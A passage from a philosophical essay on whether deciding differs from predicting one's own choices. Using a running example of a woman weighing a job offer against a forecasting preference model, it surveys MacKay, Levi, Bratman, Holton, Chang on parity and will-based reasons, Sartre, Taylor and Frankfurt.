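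It doesn't follow that every forecast becomes false when someone announces it. Ana could respond to the model in four ways.

| Ana's disposition | If told she will accept | If told she will decline | Forecast that would come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts whatever she hears | Accepts | Accepts | She will accept |
| Declines whatever she hears | Declines | Declines | She will decline |
| Goes along with the forecast | Accepts | Declines | Either |
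| Defies the forecast | Declines | Accepts | Neither |

A forecaster who knew Ana's disposition could tell her the truth in every case but the last. *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science* (Coghill, 2023) describes how MacKay dealt with a forecaster who allows for the effect of his own announcement, so that the prediction comes true if and only if the person hearing it believes it. MacKay agreed that this person would be correct to believe the prediction, but replied that they would not be incorrect to disbelieve it either, since their disbelief would make it false.

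That reply works if Ana goes along with forecasts, but not if she would accept the job whatever she heard, because then she would be mistaken to disbelieve the forecast. Coghill also objects that a forecaster might be able to ensure that she believed him, and then she could not disbelieve the prediction even if disbelieving it would involve no error. Coghill thinks MacKay's original argument contains a modal fallacy, a mistake about what is necessary or possible, but that restating it in terms of possible worlds would repair it.

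MacKay's argument is therefore most convincing for complete descriptions of what a person believes, which change when she believes anything new. "Ana will accept the job" is a much rougher description, and may still be true after she reads it. But even then, she has to make the decision herself. If she will accept the job regardless of what forecast she hears, that is presumably because of what she thinks of the job, and she would still have to reach a conclusion about it before Friday.

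### Does deliberation crowd out prediction?

The philosopher Isaac Levi went further, arguing that a person who is deliberating should assign no probability to choosing any particular option. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) defends this strong thesis and a weaker one, that she must regard each option as a serious possibility, meaning that nothing she is certain of rules it out.

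Levi uses bets to argue for the strong thesis. Suppose Ana prefers the train to the coach, and the difference is worth £5 to her. Someone offers her a bet that costs £19 and pays £20 if she takes the train.

| | Buys the bet | Refuses the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the train | £5 + £20 − £19 = £6 | £5 |
| Takes the coach | −£19 | £0 |

At any price below £20, she does best by buying the bet and taking the train. If the highest price she would pay measures how confident she is that she will take the train, she must be certain of it. Then, by the weak thesis, the coach was never one of her options. The same reasoning applies whenever she prefers one option to another, so rules of rational choice would never rule out anything she could do. Levi avoids this result by denying that the betting price measures her belief about what she will do.

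Wlodek Rabinowicz objected that Levi's argument has an absurd consequence. If Ana liked the train and the coach equally, she would pay almost £20 for a bet on either one if it were the only bet offered, because she could then make it win. Those prices can't mean that she is certain of taking both. Levi agrees that this would be absurd, but replies that her indifference doesn't determine a price for either bet. A simpler explanation is that a bet doesn't measure someone's confidence when she controls the outcome. This supports Levi's claim that such prices don't reveal beliefs, but Ana could still have a degree of confidence that no bet would reveal.

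In *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, Hájek (2016) rejects the main arguments for Levi's thesis and suggests several uses for probabilities about one's own options. Everyday experience seems to support him. Someone reading a dessert menu can be fairly sure that she will order something while still making up her mind. A man trying to give up gambling would be foolish to ignore how likely he is to enter the casino if he walks home past it.

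The gambler is choosing a route now and predicting a later decision. For the purpose of choosing the route, his later behaviour is a fact to plan around. Levi allows him to assign a probability to a choice that he isn't currently deliberating about. The dessert menu is a harder case for Levi, because the person is predicting the choice she is making. He concedes that she can have such a probability, but calls it "a useless epiphenomenon" in her deliberation. Vavova argues that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis and the best argument for it, which concerns agency. On one modest version, Ana can be 90% confident that she will accept, but cannot count that confidence in favour of accepting.

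Part of the disagreement may be verbal. Liu and Price argue that James Joyce, another critic of the thesis, rejects it because of how he uses words such as "intention", "prediction" and "belief". If "prediction" includes the confidence a person gets from having decided, deliberation often ends in a prediction. The modest version also doesn't require Ana to be unpredictable. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (Askell 2019) considers the bolder claim that nobody could always predict a free agent's choices, even with full information about her and if she never decided at random. Ana would still have a decision to make if that claim were false.

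### When a decision is only a fact about oneself

Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop but, as he approaches the table, wonders whether his resolution will hold. He can treat the resolution as a psychological fact and estimate its strength, and his record suggests that it's weak. But while he is only estimating its strength, he isn't renewing it. If he ignores his record, though, he may be fooling himself. Moran thinks each point of view can look like evasion when seen from the other.

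Moran's *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear* (2004) makes clear that observing oneself isn't always a way of avoiding responsibility. Jane Heal had described a person who is asked to take on a burdensome task, remembers with shame how he failed before, and wonders whether he can be trusted this time. Moran agrees that this person is behaving responsibly. Corbi (2007) argues that much of what Moran describes as an interplay between the two attitudes happens within deliberation. On that account, Ana could include in her deliberation a forecast that she will accept and then pull out in August, but she would still have to decide what to do about it.

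Moran also admits that people's power to make up their minds by reasoning is "partial, fragile, and imperfect". If Ana always gives in an hour before a deadline, even after deciding to decline, the model can predict what she will do on Friday better than she can. Her decision gives her special authority about her future only to the extent that she tends to carry out her decisions.

### Intentions as parts of plans

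Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) explains what deciding adds to beliefs and desires. Many philosophers had tried to explain intentional action with beliefs and desires alone. Bratman argued that intentions are a separate kind of state. People need them because they have limited time to think and must coordinate their actions with other people and with what they themselves will do later. Someone who only desires to play basketball this afternoon still has to weigh that desire against others. Once he intends to play, the matter is settled, and he normally stops weighing the pros and cons.

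People also tend not to reconsider an intention once they have formed it. If Ana intends to move in September, she doesn't reopen the question every morning, though she might if her sister fell ill. Her intention also gives her further things to work out, such as how to find a flat and end her lease, and it rules out a pottery course that meets in her old town every Thursday in October. Bratman describes plans as partial, because people settle the main point first and fill in the details later. He holds that a person's plans should be consistent with each other and with her beliefs, and that she should settle on the necessary means in time. Desires don't have to meet these standards, so Ana can want to live full-time in two cities even though she can't sensibly plan to.

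Intentions differ from predictions too. Bratman imagines someone who intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home but knows that he often cycles past it without thinking. He has decided to stop but may not believe that he will. This goes against the suggestion that deciding always brings certainty, but it strengthens the distinction between deciding and predicting. His intention gives him a reason to tie a ribbon to his handlebars as a reminder, whereas merely predicting that he would forget would not.

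### Two equally good roads

On Sunday, Ana is driving to see a friend. The coast road and the inland road take the same time and she finds them equally pleasant, so she prefers neither. If she kept looking for a preference, she would never leave the house, so at breakfast she settles on the coast road.

That gives her something to plan around. She arranges to meet a cousin for lunch in a harbour town, tells her friend which way she'll be coming, and checks that the bridge is open. She turns down an invitation to coffee in a village on the inland road, because she can't accept it without changing her plan. None of this would have made sense before breakfast. Yet if someone asks her which road she prefers, she can truthfully say she doesn't mind. If she makes the same trip next month, with nothing arranged, she may again have no preference between the roads.

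Having lunch plans on the coast road is different from liking it more. A behaviourist might miss this difference and say that she now prefers the coast road, since she would take it if she had to choose. Choosing it may also have made her like it slightly more, as some of the free-choice experiments would suggest, but her plan doesn't depend on that. A preference model that represented her tastes perfectly would have given each road a 50% chance before breakfast. To predict her route better afterwards, it would need her decision as an input.

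Once she has invited her cousin, she has an ordinary reason to keep to the coast road, because otherwise he will eat alone. It is less clear whether she has a reason in the minute after she decides, before she has arranged anything, when she could switch to the inland road and lose nothing. In later work, collected in *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* (2018), Bratman considers people who keep switching between such options when nothing new has come up. He argues that governing one's own life over time involves some continuity in one's plans, and that this gives a planning agent a reason not to keep switching. For a Sunday drive, that reason must be very weak. It matters more for Ana's career, since she could spend years moving back and forth between two good lives without getting far in either.

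### Can a bad decision justify itself?

If deciding gave people reasons, it might give them too many. Critics call this problem bootstrapping, after the idea of lifting oneself by one's bootstraps. Suppose Ana has slightly more reason to rent a flat in the new city than to buy one, because she may not stay.

1. Deciding to do something gives a person an extra reason to do it.
2. Ana carelessly decides to buy.
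3. She now has an extra reason to buy, and because the two options were close, it tips the balance.
4. So buying has become what she has most reason to do, just because she decided badly.

Almost everyone agrees that the conclusion is absurd. If she had already paid a deposit, the money at stake could give her a real reason to go ahead, but here she has only made up her mind.

Bratman rejects the first premise in the form that the argument needs. He holds that an intention provides what he calls a framework reason, which affects which options Ana should consider but isn't weighed with her other reasons. Given her plan to buy, she needs to look at mortgages and can ignore adverts for rented rooms. Within the plan, one mortgage may be more reasonable than another. But anyone can set the plan aside and ask whether she should buy at all, and her decision adds nothing to the case for buying. The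 requirement that her plans fit together doesn't favour buying either, because she can meet it by giving up the plan as well as by finding a mortgage.

Bratman's later appeal to self-governance complicates this answer slightly. If continuity matters for its own sake, a decision seems to give some reason to stick with it. This does no harm when two roads are equally good, because it can't make a worse option win. But renting the flat was only slightly better, so Bratman has to hold either that continuity counts for less than that difference or that it doesn't count in favour of plans that were unreasonable to begin with.

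Richard Holton, in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), concentrates on whether to reopen a decision, especially a resolution, which is an intention formed to withstand later temptation. Suppose Ana resolves on Monday to tell her manager on Friday that she is leaving, knowing that she'll be nervous. On Friday, she begins to feel that next week would do just as well. If she reconsidered in that mood, she might well conclude that she should wait. Holton argues that it can be rational for her not to reconsider, because people do better overall if they tend not to reconsider resolutions when facing the temptations those resolutions were meant to overcome. She can act on Monday's decision without having gained any new reason to speak on Friday.

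Under the same policy, she should reconsider if her reasons for the resolution no longer hold, if circumstances turn out to be importantly different from what she expected, or if she made a serious mistake in her original reasoning. She should therefore reconsider the careless decision to buy a flat as soon as she notices the mistake. Holton argues that refusing to reconsider need not mean ignoring evidence, because a person can be aware of the arguments against her resolution, and even rehearse them, without treating the question as open. That seems right for brief nerves on a Friday, but it's less convincing if she has come to believe firmly that speaking now would be a mistake.

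Neither answer depends on Ruth Chang's stronger claim that a person's will can create reasons, or on the idea that people make themselves who they are by choosing. Bratman and Holton show how a decision can change what it's sensible for Ana to think about and do next, even if it doesn't change the merits of her options. The decision gives her an intention she didn't have when she read the forecast on Wednesday, and it can do so without creating a new preference. The constitutive view makes a stronger claim, that choices partly constitute preferences.

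### Adopting someone else's plan

A plan can coordinate a person's day just as well when someone else came up with it. If Ana's cousin had suggested the coast road and lunch at the harbour, and she had agreed, her intention would still lead her to check the bridge and turn down coffee in the inland village, as it does when she thinks of the route herself. The suggestion could equally have come from her preference model.

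It does matter that Ana adopts it. Suppose the model accepts the job for her without asking and tells her afterwards. She can treat the move as something that is going to happen and arrange things around it, as she might around a train timetable. If the firm then loses the acceptance letter, she may just conclude that she won't be moving after all. Someone who intended to move would ring the firm and send another copy. Ana may well come to intend the move once she hears about it, but then she will have settled the question herself, later than the model did and perhaps with fewer options left.

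An adopted plan can also be harder to revise well. Holton's tests for revising a plan are whether the original reasons still hold and whether circumstances have changed in ways that matter to them. If the model gives no reasons and Ana takes the job only on its recommendation, she won't know whether a pay freeze or her sister's pregnancy undermines that recommendation. She could ask the model each time, but then she might follow a coherent plan for years without being able to tell on her own when she should give it up.

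## Hard choices and reasons created by commitment

On Bratman's account, Ana's decision can guide her plans without adding anything to the case for the job. Ruth Chang argues that a person can sometimes add to the case for an option by an act of will, at least when the choice is hard. In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) calls a choice between two options hard when each is better in some respects that matter, yet neither seems at least as good as the other overall. Ana's choice is hard in this sense, because each life has advantages the other lacks, and she can't say that either is better overall or that they are equally good.

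### The sorbet and the pie

Chang's main example is a choice of dessert. A diner tastes a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and all that matters is which tastes better to her right now. The sorbet is tart and cold and the pie is sweet and warm, and she judges that neither tastes better. Then someone adds whipped cream to the pie. The cream improves the pie, but she still doesn't think it tastes better than the sorbet. These judgements are the premises of the small improvement argument.

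1. The plain pie tastes neither better nor worse than the sorbet.
2. The pie with cream tastes better than the plain pie.
3. The pie with cream doesn't taste better than the sorbet.
4. If the plain pie and the sorbet tasted equally good, anything better than the pie would also be better than the sorbet. The pie with cream would then taste better than the sorbet, which contradicts step 3. So they don't taste equally good.
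5. So the plain pie is not better than the sorbet, worse than it or equally good.

Ana's choice between the two roads on her Sunday drive was different. She found them equally good, so if roadworks had added ten minutes to the inland road, that would have been enough reason to take the coast road. But if her new employer offered another £200 a year, she would probably be as torn about the job as before.

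Ronald de Sousa published a version of this argument in 1974, and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz later used it to argue that some options can't be compared. Chang thinks these options can be compared, but that the result need not be "better", "worse" or "equally good".

### Parity

Chang calls the fourth result parity. Two options are on a par when the difference in value between them has some size but favours neither. The difference between the sorbet and the pie isn't zero, as it would be between the sorbet and itself, because they give very different kinds of pleasure, but their overall value is similar. Two essays that both earn a B can also be on a par, if one is original but poorly developed and the other is well written but only repeats what the class covered.

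Two things either weigh the same or one is heavier. Chang argues that we shouldn't assume values can be compared in just these ways, because weight is only a quantity, while values such as pleasure and beauty also have qualities.

| | Better than | Equally good | On a par |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the difference favour one option? | Yes | No | No |
| How large is the difference? | Above zero | Zero | Above zero |
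| If it holds between A and B, does it hold between B and A? | No | Yes | Yes |
| If it holds between A and B, and between B and C, must it hold between A and C? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it hold between an option and itself? | No | Yes | No |

Parity isn't transitive. In the dessert example, the pie with cream is on a par with the sorbet, and the sorbet is on a par with the plain pie, but the pie with cream is better than the plain pie. For the same reason, one option can be better in one respect and on a par in every other without being better overall. A legal career might pay more than a philosophical one, be on a par with it otherwise, and still not be better overall.

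An ordinary utility function can't represent parity. It would have to give the sorbet the same number as both the plain pie and the pie with cream, so the two pies would also have the same number. (Chang has proposed an AI design that allows for parity, according to Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin's *Ruth Chang, DPhil*.) But the problem might not be visible in the diner's choices. If she followed the logistic rule with b equal to 1, and the cream were worth 0.1, she would choose the plain pie over the sorbet 50% of the time and the pie with cream about 52% of the time. An observer would need to watch thousands of dinners to notice the difference.

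### Ignorance of which option is better

Perhaps one option really is better and the person can't tell which. Someone might lift two suitcases that feel about equally heavy, then slip a magazine into one of them. That suitcase is now heavier than before, but it still doesn't feel heavier than the other. This doesn't show that suitcases can stand in a fourth relation of weight, besides heavier, lighter and equally heavy. If Ana is in a similar position, the evidential view may be right that she already has a ranking she hasn't worked out.

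Chang chose desserts partly to answer this objection. The diner has authority over what tastes better to her now, so there is no hidden fact for her to discover. If one spoonful of cream is too little for her to be sure that the pie has improved, she can add another. But the extra cream makes her sure only about how the two pies compare. She may still be much less precise when she compares a warm, sweet dish with a cold, tart one, just as she can know that adding the magazine made one suitcase heavier without knowing which suitcase is heaviest.

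Chang also argues that people can decide without being certain how the options compare. Someone on her way to work may be sure enough that she switched off the kitchen lights, though she would need to be surer that she hadn't left a baby in the car. Similarly, a person could be sure enough that neither option is better and that they aren't equally good. Chang accepts that it is harder to be sure enough when more is at stake. The argument is therefore least secure for choices such as Ana's, and Chang has to extend it to them from easier cases.

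### Vagueness

In *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997), John Broome argues that in hard cases it is vague which option is better. Suppose Ana's new employer could offer any salary. Staying would be better if the salary were low enough, and taking the job would be better if it were high enough. For a range of salaries in between, neither option seems better. It would be strange if this range ended at an exact figure, so that one more pound made taking the job better.

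Broome argues that the whole range is vague. At those salaries it is neither true nor false that the job is better, much as it can be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. If it were simply false throughout the range that either option is better, then near the top it would be false that staying is better but unclear whether the job is. Broome holds that this imbalance is enough to make the job better, in which case it isn't unclear after all. If he is right that the range is vague, the first step of the small improvement argument isn't true, because it says that the pie is definitely not better.

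Broome's principle about imbalance is open to question. Near the top of the range, we can rule out that staying is better, but that doesn't settle whether the job is better or neither option is.

Chang objects that if it were merely indeterminate what to do, a person could reasonably settle the matter any way she liked, which would not explain why hard choices are hard. A defender of vagueness could answer that Ana hesitates because so much depends on where she draws the line. People may calmly draw an arbitrary line when sorting paint samples, but not when it determines where they will live.

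### Incomparability

In Chang's sense, two options are incommensurable when their value can't be measured in a common unit. That alone doesn't make a choice hard. A slice of pie and a lifetime's achievement have no common unit of value, but the achievement is plainly better. Options are incomparable when no comparison holds between them, which is often what Raz means by "incommensurable".

Raz argues that people can choose rationally between options that can't be compared. On his view, a choice is rational if a good reason supports it and no stronger reason counts against it. Ana has good reasons to go and good reasons to stay, and neither set outweighs the other, so she may do either. This also explains how two sensible people in her position could choose different lives without either making a mistake.

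Chang replies that "neither is worse" can mean either that the options were compared and neither came out worse, or only that they could not be compared. Chang thinks only the first can justify a choice. But Raz can deny that reasons must yield a comparison before they can justify a choice, since each of Ana's reasons already makes sense of the life it favours.

Chang (2012), in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, adds that if the options in hard choices were incomparable, people would have to be mistaken about what they experience when choosing, which she finds implausible. Someone who compares two careers for months does seem to be comparing them. But she also usually feels that she is looking for an answer that already exists. If the careers are on a par, her reasons don't yet favour either one, so parity may also imply that this feeling is mistaken.

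### Picking, tossing a coin and drifting

Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, in *Picking and Choosing* (1977), distinguish between choosing an option because we prefer it and picking one when we are indifferent. A shopper who wants a tin of soup picks one from a row of identical tins, much as Ana settled on the coast road. Chang treats picking as a rational response to equally good options. She calls an arbitrary choice between incomparable options "plumping", and thinks it falls outside rational agency. Her example is Jean-Paul Sartre's young man, who must either join the Free French or stay with his mother. According to Sartre, he has no prior reasons or values to guide him.

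| How the options compare | What the person can do |
|---|---|
| One is better, but she can't tell which | Look for more information, then go by her best guess |
| It is vague which is better | Settle the matter arbitrarily |
| They can't be compared | Raz: choose whichever she wants. Chang: plump for one |
| They are equally good | Pick one, by tossing a coin if she likes |
| They are on a par | Commit to one or drift into it |

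Chang says it would be irrational to toss a coin between two careers that are on a par. A coin toss suits a choice between tins of soup because nothing important distinguishes them, but two careers differ substantially, even though the difference favours neither. The Wellcome Centre for Ethics and Humanities makes a similar point about medical decisions in which relieving suffering may conflict with supporting life. It suggests that people acknowledge how special these values are by choosing actively, but not by leaving the matter to chance.

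But Chang also holds that drifting is rational. A drifter might go to law school because it is the easiest path or because it will please his parents, without committing himself to either reason. He shows no more respect for the values at stake than someone who tosses a coin. He also gives up control over his reasons, which is another objection Chang could raise to tossing a coin. These arguments may show that committing is better than tossing a coin, but they don't show that tossing a coin is irrational if drifting is not.

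### Reasons that come from the will

Davia's *A Defense of Hybrid Voluntarism* describes three common answers to what makes something a reason for action: facts independent of anyone's mind, the person's desires, and acts of will. Chang combines the last answer with the others in a view she calls hybrid voluntarism. On this view, people have both given reasons, which don't depend on their wills, and will-based reasons, which they create by committing to something.

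Chang (2013), in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, uses a hospital visit to illustrate how commitment can create reasons. You are dating Harry, who is ill, and you notice that his bedpan is full. You may see this as the nurses' job if you haven't committed to him, but if you have, it may strike you as a reason to empty the bedpan yourself. Chang says that by committing to Harry you willed his interests to be reasons for you. She compares this to stipulating the meaning of a new word, as a teacher might with "glig" to mean clearly written, interesting and insightful.

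Ana could commit to the interesting work in the same way. The work is already a given reason to take the job, and if she puts her will behind it, it also becomes a will-based reason. She may then have most reason to take the job, which wasn't true before.

Chang limits this power by holding that a will-based reason can exist only if given reasons don't fully settle what to do, and that it can never reverse their ranking of the options. Suppose a cancer researcher has more reason to keep her kidney than to give it to Harry, because surgery would delay a vaccine, but how much more is indeterminate. By committing to Harry, she can give herself a reason to donate, but she can't make donating what she has most reason to do. This protects Chang's view from the bootstrapping objection, because Ana's careless decision to buy a flat couldn't make buying better than renting.

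### The argument for created reasons

*Hard Choices* summarises the argument for this power in three steps, which support a conditional conclusion.

1. Committing to something involves willing it to be a reason, and we can't explain this in terms of beliefs, desires, intentions or plans.
2. Willing something to be a reason presupposes that one can succeed in making it a reason, just as stipulating a word's meaning presupposes that one can give it that meaning.
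3. It is implausible that a principle independent of the will gives people reasons on condition that they do something that presupposes they can create reasons.
4. So if commitments change people's reasons, they do so by creating new ones, and not by triggering a principle that already applied.

Chang defends the first step by describing what a commitment must be like. A person can decide to make one, it can begin at a particular time and last, it can be rational without being rationally required, and it explains why she has reasons she would otherwise lack. People can't decide to believe or want something, so a commitment isn't a belief or a desire. A man can also be committed to his morning exercises without wanting to do them. A person can decide to endorse a desire, but that endorsement is directed at her own mind, whereas a commitment to someone else is directed at that person.

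Intentions come closer to explaining how commitment creates reasons, because people can form them by deciding. But intending to cut off your thumb at noon gives you no reason to do it. Bratman describes a more promising candidate, a policy of treating a consideration as a reason when deliberating. Chang objects that if the consideration is already a reason, the policy doesn't explain why, and if it isn't, the person is only pretending that it is.

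Chang also says that combining these states won't help, because each lacks something a commitment needs. This doesn't follow, since a combination can have features its parts lack. Ana could decide to organise her life around research, and her long-standing love of it could explain why she has reasons to do so. Together, the decision and the love might meet all of Chang's requirements for a commitment.

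The third step also needs more support. Someone who swears an oath by Zeus presupposes that Zeus exists, but may still have a reason to keep her word. Likewise, a principle could give people reasons when they commit themselves, even if they wrongly thought they were creating those reasons. Chang replies that a perfectly rational person who saw the mistake could no longer make commitments, and that a good theory should allow her to. Chang argues more generally in *Do We Have Normative Powers?* that norms, principles, interests and values can't explain how an act of will gives people a special freedom to determine their reasons. A critic can accept this but deny that people have that freedom.

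### Promises and resolute choice

A promise needs someone to receive it, but a fan can commit to a film star who has never heard of him. According to Chang, promises and commitments also create reasons differently. If Ana promises to start in September, she meets a condition in a principle that already applied to her, that people have reason to do what they promise. Her commitment to interesting work needs no such principle, because her will itself makes the work an additional reason. Hume found it mysterious that a promise could create an obligation by mere will. Chang can explain promises without relying on the will alone, but she accepts that private commitments work in roughly the way Hume found mysterious.

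In decision theory, "resolute choice" means sticking to a plan because one adopted it earlier. A resolute person can avoid being led through a series of trades that leaves her worse off, like the one in which Lichtenstein and Slovic's student lost 150 points. Chang's commitments, by contrast, need not depend on past choices and don't bind a person in the future. Ana can commit to a career she had never taken seriously and withdraw the next day.

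### Wanting an option and weighting its reasons

Raz also gives the will a role when reasons run out. In his example, which Chang discusses, a pear and a banana are incomparable. Raz thinks that once reasons have failed to settle the matter, wanting the pear can make it rational to choose it, even though the want isn't a reason that bears on which fruit is better. Chang objects that if the want was relevant from the start, Raz counts it twice, and if it wasn't, he has changed the question.

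Chang's own view may seem open to the same objection, because Ana's interesting work counts once as a given reason and again when she commits to it. Chang answers that the two reasons have different sources and that the second didn't exist until Ana created it, whereas the person already wanted the pear. That answer works only if people can create reasons, so someone still undecided about that can't use the objection against Raz.

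Robert Nozick, in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), proposed that a decision gives weights to reasons. Before Ana decides, closeness to her sister and interesting work both count, but exactly how much isn't fixed. She settles their weights by deciding, and this guides her later decisions as a precedent guides a court. Nozick's view requires no new reasons, only more definite weights for the ones she has. It also explains why taking this job should affect how Ana chooses the next one, which Chang's view leaves open. But Nozick needs some limit on the weights a person can assign, or she could justify a terrible choice by weighting its few advantages heavily enough. Chang's rule that given reasons come first provides such a limit.

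### Can a person commit to anything?

A common objection to theories that base reasons on the will is that a gangster could will himself a reason to shoot a rival in the knees. Chang answers that the gangster may create such a reason, but that his given reasons against the shooting still prevail. She also accepts a logical limit on which facts you can make into reasons. For example, you can't make the fact that you are wearing red shoes a reason to give Harry a kidney, because it isn't the kind of fact that could count in favour of doing so.

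Schaab (2019), in *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint*, doubts that logic can impose that limit. The red shoes seem irrelevant because of our ordinary views about what counts as a reason, and those views shouldn't restrict a will that can create reasons. In Schaab's harder case, Jane's given reasons don't settle whether she should choose banking or painting, and she wills the chance to disappoint poor loan applicants to be a reason for banking. Because banking is permissible, Chang's rule about given reasons doesn't prevent her from choosing it for this cruel reason.

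Chang could reply that some of Jane's given reasons count against making that commitment, since Chang allows that given reasons can count for or against creating a will-based reason. But if Jane makes the commitment anyway, her cruelty has apparently made banking the career she has most reason to pursue. To avoid this result, Chang would need to restrict which considerations a person can make into reasons, not just how much difference those reasons can make.

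### If a commitment can be dropped at will

If Ana can create a reason by an act of will, she can also remove it by withdrawing her will. Chang accepts this but denies that it makes commitments trivial. The reasons a person had for committing may remain, and acting on a commitment often creates given reasons. If Harry has come to rely on you, leaving him may wrong him even after you have withdrawn your commitment. Chang thinks it is right that a teenager who loses interest in a pop star owes him nothing.

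Schaab argues that a genuine reason must be one a person can fail to follow. If Ana commits to interesting work and then turns down the job, it is unclear whether she has acted against her reason or just withdrawn it. Chang's account leaves room for failure because a commitment can last without constant attention. Ana might still see the work as a reason to go but decline out of fear. It is harder to say what she would have done wrong if fear had led her to withdraw the commitment a minute before declining.

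Schaab proposes that committing means holding oneself accountable, which creates an obligation to oneself. This explains more easily how Ana could fail. But if the obligation rests on her own authority, she may be able to release herself from it, so Schaab also has to explain why she can't do so whenever the obligation becomes inconvenient.

### Is the difference only psychological?

A sceptic can accept that Harry's bedpan strikes you differently after you commit to him but deny that you have a new reason to empty it. The experiments on choice give the sceptic some support. People often rate an option higher after choosing it, and some people who were tricked into defending a face they had rejected later preferred it. If choices and beliefs about them can change what people like, Ana's commitment could make interesting work seem more important to her without making it a stronger reason.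 Chang mentions evidence that the brain works differently when people follow external reasons than when they are guided from within, but a sceptic would expect that too, because a change in liking also comes from within.

The case for created reasons therefore depends on what they would explain. Chang (2009), in *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, observes that some people have most reason to work on Wall Street, while others have most reason to teach or to work for political causes. She doubts that passive facts about their psychology and circumstances explain these differences. Raz can explain the same people's careers by saying each person had enough reason for several and chose one. On his view, Ana could truthfully say later that she had good reason to take the job, but not that her commitment had given her more reason to take it than to stay.

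## Whether people make themselves by choosing

On Chang's account, a person can create reasons only where her given reasons leave the matter open. Jean-Paul Sartre gave choice a much larger role. In *Existentialism is a Humanism*, Sartre (1946) describes the student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. The student's brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, his father was leaning towards collaboration, and his mother lived only for him. If he stayed, he would certainly help her. If he left to avenge his brother, he might get stuck in a Spanish camp or end up filling in forms in an office, and so help nobody.

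### No answer before the student acts

Sartre argues that, before the student chose, nothing could settle whether he should stay with his mother or join the soldiers. Christian teaching requires him to love his neighbour, but it doesn't settle whether he owes more to his mother or to the soldiers. Kant's ethics forbids treating people as mere means, but the student risks doing that to the soldiers if he stays and to his mother if he goes.

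The student decided to trust his feelings and stay if he loved his mother enough to give up everything else for her. Sartre thinks this is circular, because only staying could show that he loved her that much. He writes that "feeling is formed by the deeds that one does". An adviser can't help either, since someone who consults a priest from the Resistance already knows roughly what the priest will recommend. Sartre told the student that he was free and had to invent his own answer.

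Staying with his mother could be the best evidence that Sartre's student loves her, or it could be part of what makes his love so strong. Sartre needs the second claim, but a son whom the police arrest on his way home may love his mother as much as one who gets there. Sartre would probably reject this example, because he holds that there is no love apart from deeds of love, and that Racine's genius consists of the tragedies he wrote, not of any he might have written. This view resembles behaviourism about actual choices, but Samuelson wanted to predict demand, whereas Sartre wanted people to stop using talents and feelings they had never acted on as excuses.

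According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean-Paul Sartre*, the philosopher Max Scheler thought that people discover images of the sort of person they should be, while Sartre insisted that people create these images.

### A dilemma needs claims that nobody chose

Charles Taylor uses the student's story to argue against Sartre in "Responsibility for Self" (1976, reprinted in Watson's *Free Will*, 1982). He rejects the idea that all values rest on radical choice, meaning a choice that isn't based on any reasons.

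1. The student faces a terrible dilemma because his mother and his country both have a serious claim on him.
2. If he had created those claims by choosing, he could end the dilemma by declaring one of them void. He could also create a terrible dilemma about whether to buy an ice cream.
3. He can't do either of these things.
4. So his choice didn't create the claims, even if only a choice can settle which one he follows.

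A defender of Sartre could accept this conclusion and say that the student's choice determines only how much each claim counts. The lecture partly supports that reading, because Sartre describes the student as hesitating between two moralities that are both too abstract to decide his case. Sartre's view would then be close to Nozick's idea that decisions give weights to reasons. But Taylor's argument does count against Sartre's claim that when a military leader orders an attack, the course he takes has value only because he chooses it.

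Taylor also doubts that a radical choice could create an obligation at all. Suppose a man's mother is ill, and his only alternative to staying with her is a holiday on the Riviera. The sunshine attracts him, but a sense of obligation to his mother can't motivate him to stay if the obligation will exist only once he has chosen. If he gradually comes to see that he owes it to her to stay, he is recognising an obligation, not choosing one. If he just finds himself unpacking his suitcase, he hasn't chosen anything. If he does whatever attracts him more, he is acting on a preference, and would be rationalising if he called it a duty afterwards.

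### Finding words for what matters

Taylor replaces radical choice with what he calls strong evaluation. Someone who puts off lunch so that she can swim first is only weighing one pleasure against another. But if she refuses to run away because running would be cowardly, she is judging her desire to run and the kind of person who would give in to it. Taylor thinks people arrive at such judgements by trying to put into words an initially confused sense of what matters, rather than by choosing them.

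In one of Taylor's examples, a man who overeats sees his struggle as one between dignity and degradation. A friend persuades him to think only about cholesterol, fitness and how much enjoyment he will get overall. He may go on refusing cream cake, but the new description has changed his desire to refuse it, because he no longer sees it as a matter of self-respect. The description could still be wrong, for instance if he adopted it to avoid facing something in his life he was ashamed of.

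Ana could describe her reluctance to leave as loyalty to her sister or as fear of an unfamiliar place. If she calls it fear, she will probably try to overcome it, and it may fade. But if she felt no reluctance last year about moving to an unfamiliar district closer to her sister, "fear" would be a poor description. Her past can therefore be evidence against an interpretation, even though interpreting her reluctance also helps to shape it. This puts Taylor between the evidential and constitutive views. But it is interpretation that shapes her reluctance, and Ana could interpret it without choosing either job.

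In the false-feedback experiments, people moved towards political answers they had mistakenly defended as their own. This is a difficulty for Taylor, because it means a person can come to accept an articulation that isn't faithful to anything she felt before, and she may not notice. Taylor advises us to look again and to treat even our most basic terms as open to revision. But he accepts that we have no fixed yardstick for doing this, so Ana could follow his advice carefully and still not know whether she had uncovered her loyalty or talked herself into it.

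### Making a desire one's own

Harry Frankfurt is less concerned with whether desires are worthy than with whether they are a person's own. Frankfurt (2005) says people can divide their consciousness, so that they observe a feeling from a distance while still having it, and can then approve or disapprove of it. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", a 1971 essay also in Watson's collection, he calls a desire to do something a first-order desire. A second-order desire is a desire about one's desires, and a second-order volition is a wish for a particular first-order desire to move one to act.

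Frankfurt illustrates the difference with two drug addicts, neither of whom can resist the drug. One hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to abstain. He can truthfully say that the craving moves him against his will, even though it is his own craving. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on, though he may reason cleverly about how to get the drug.

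Suppose Ana wants to tell her sister about a job offer, but also wants to put off the conversation because she dreads it. On Sunday she says nothing.

| Ana's attitude to her two desires | What her silence amounts to |
|---|---|
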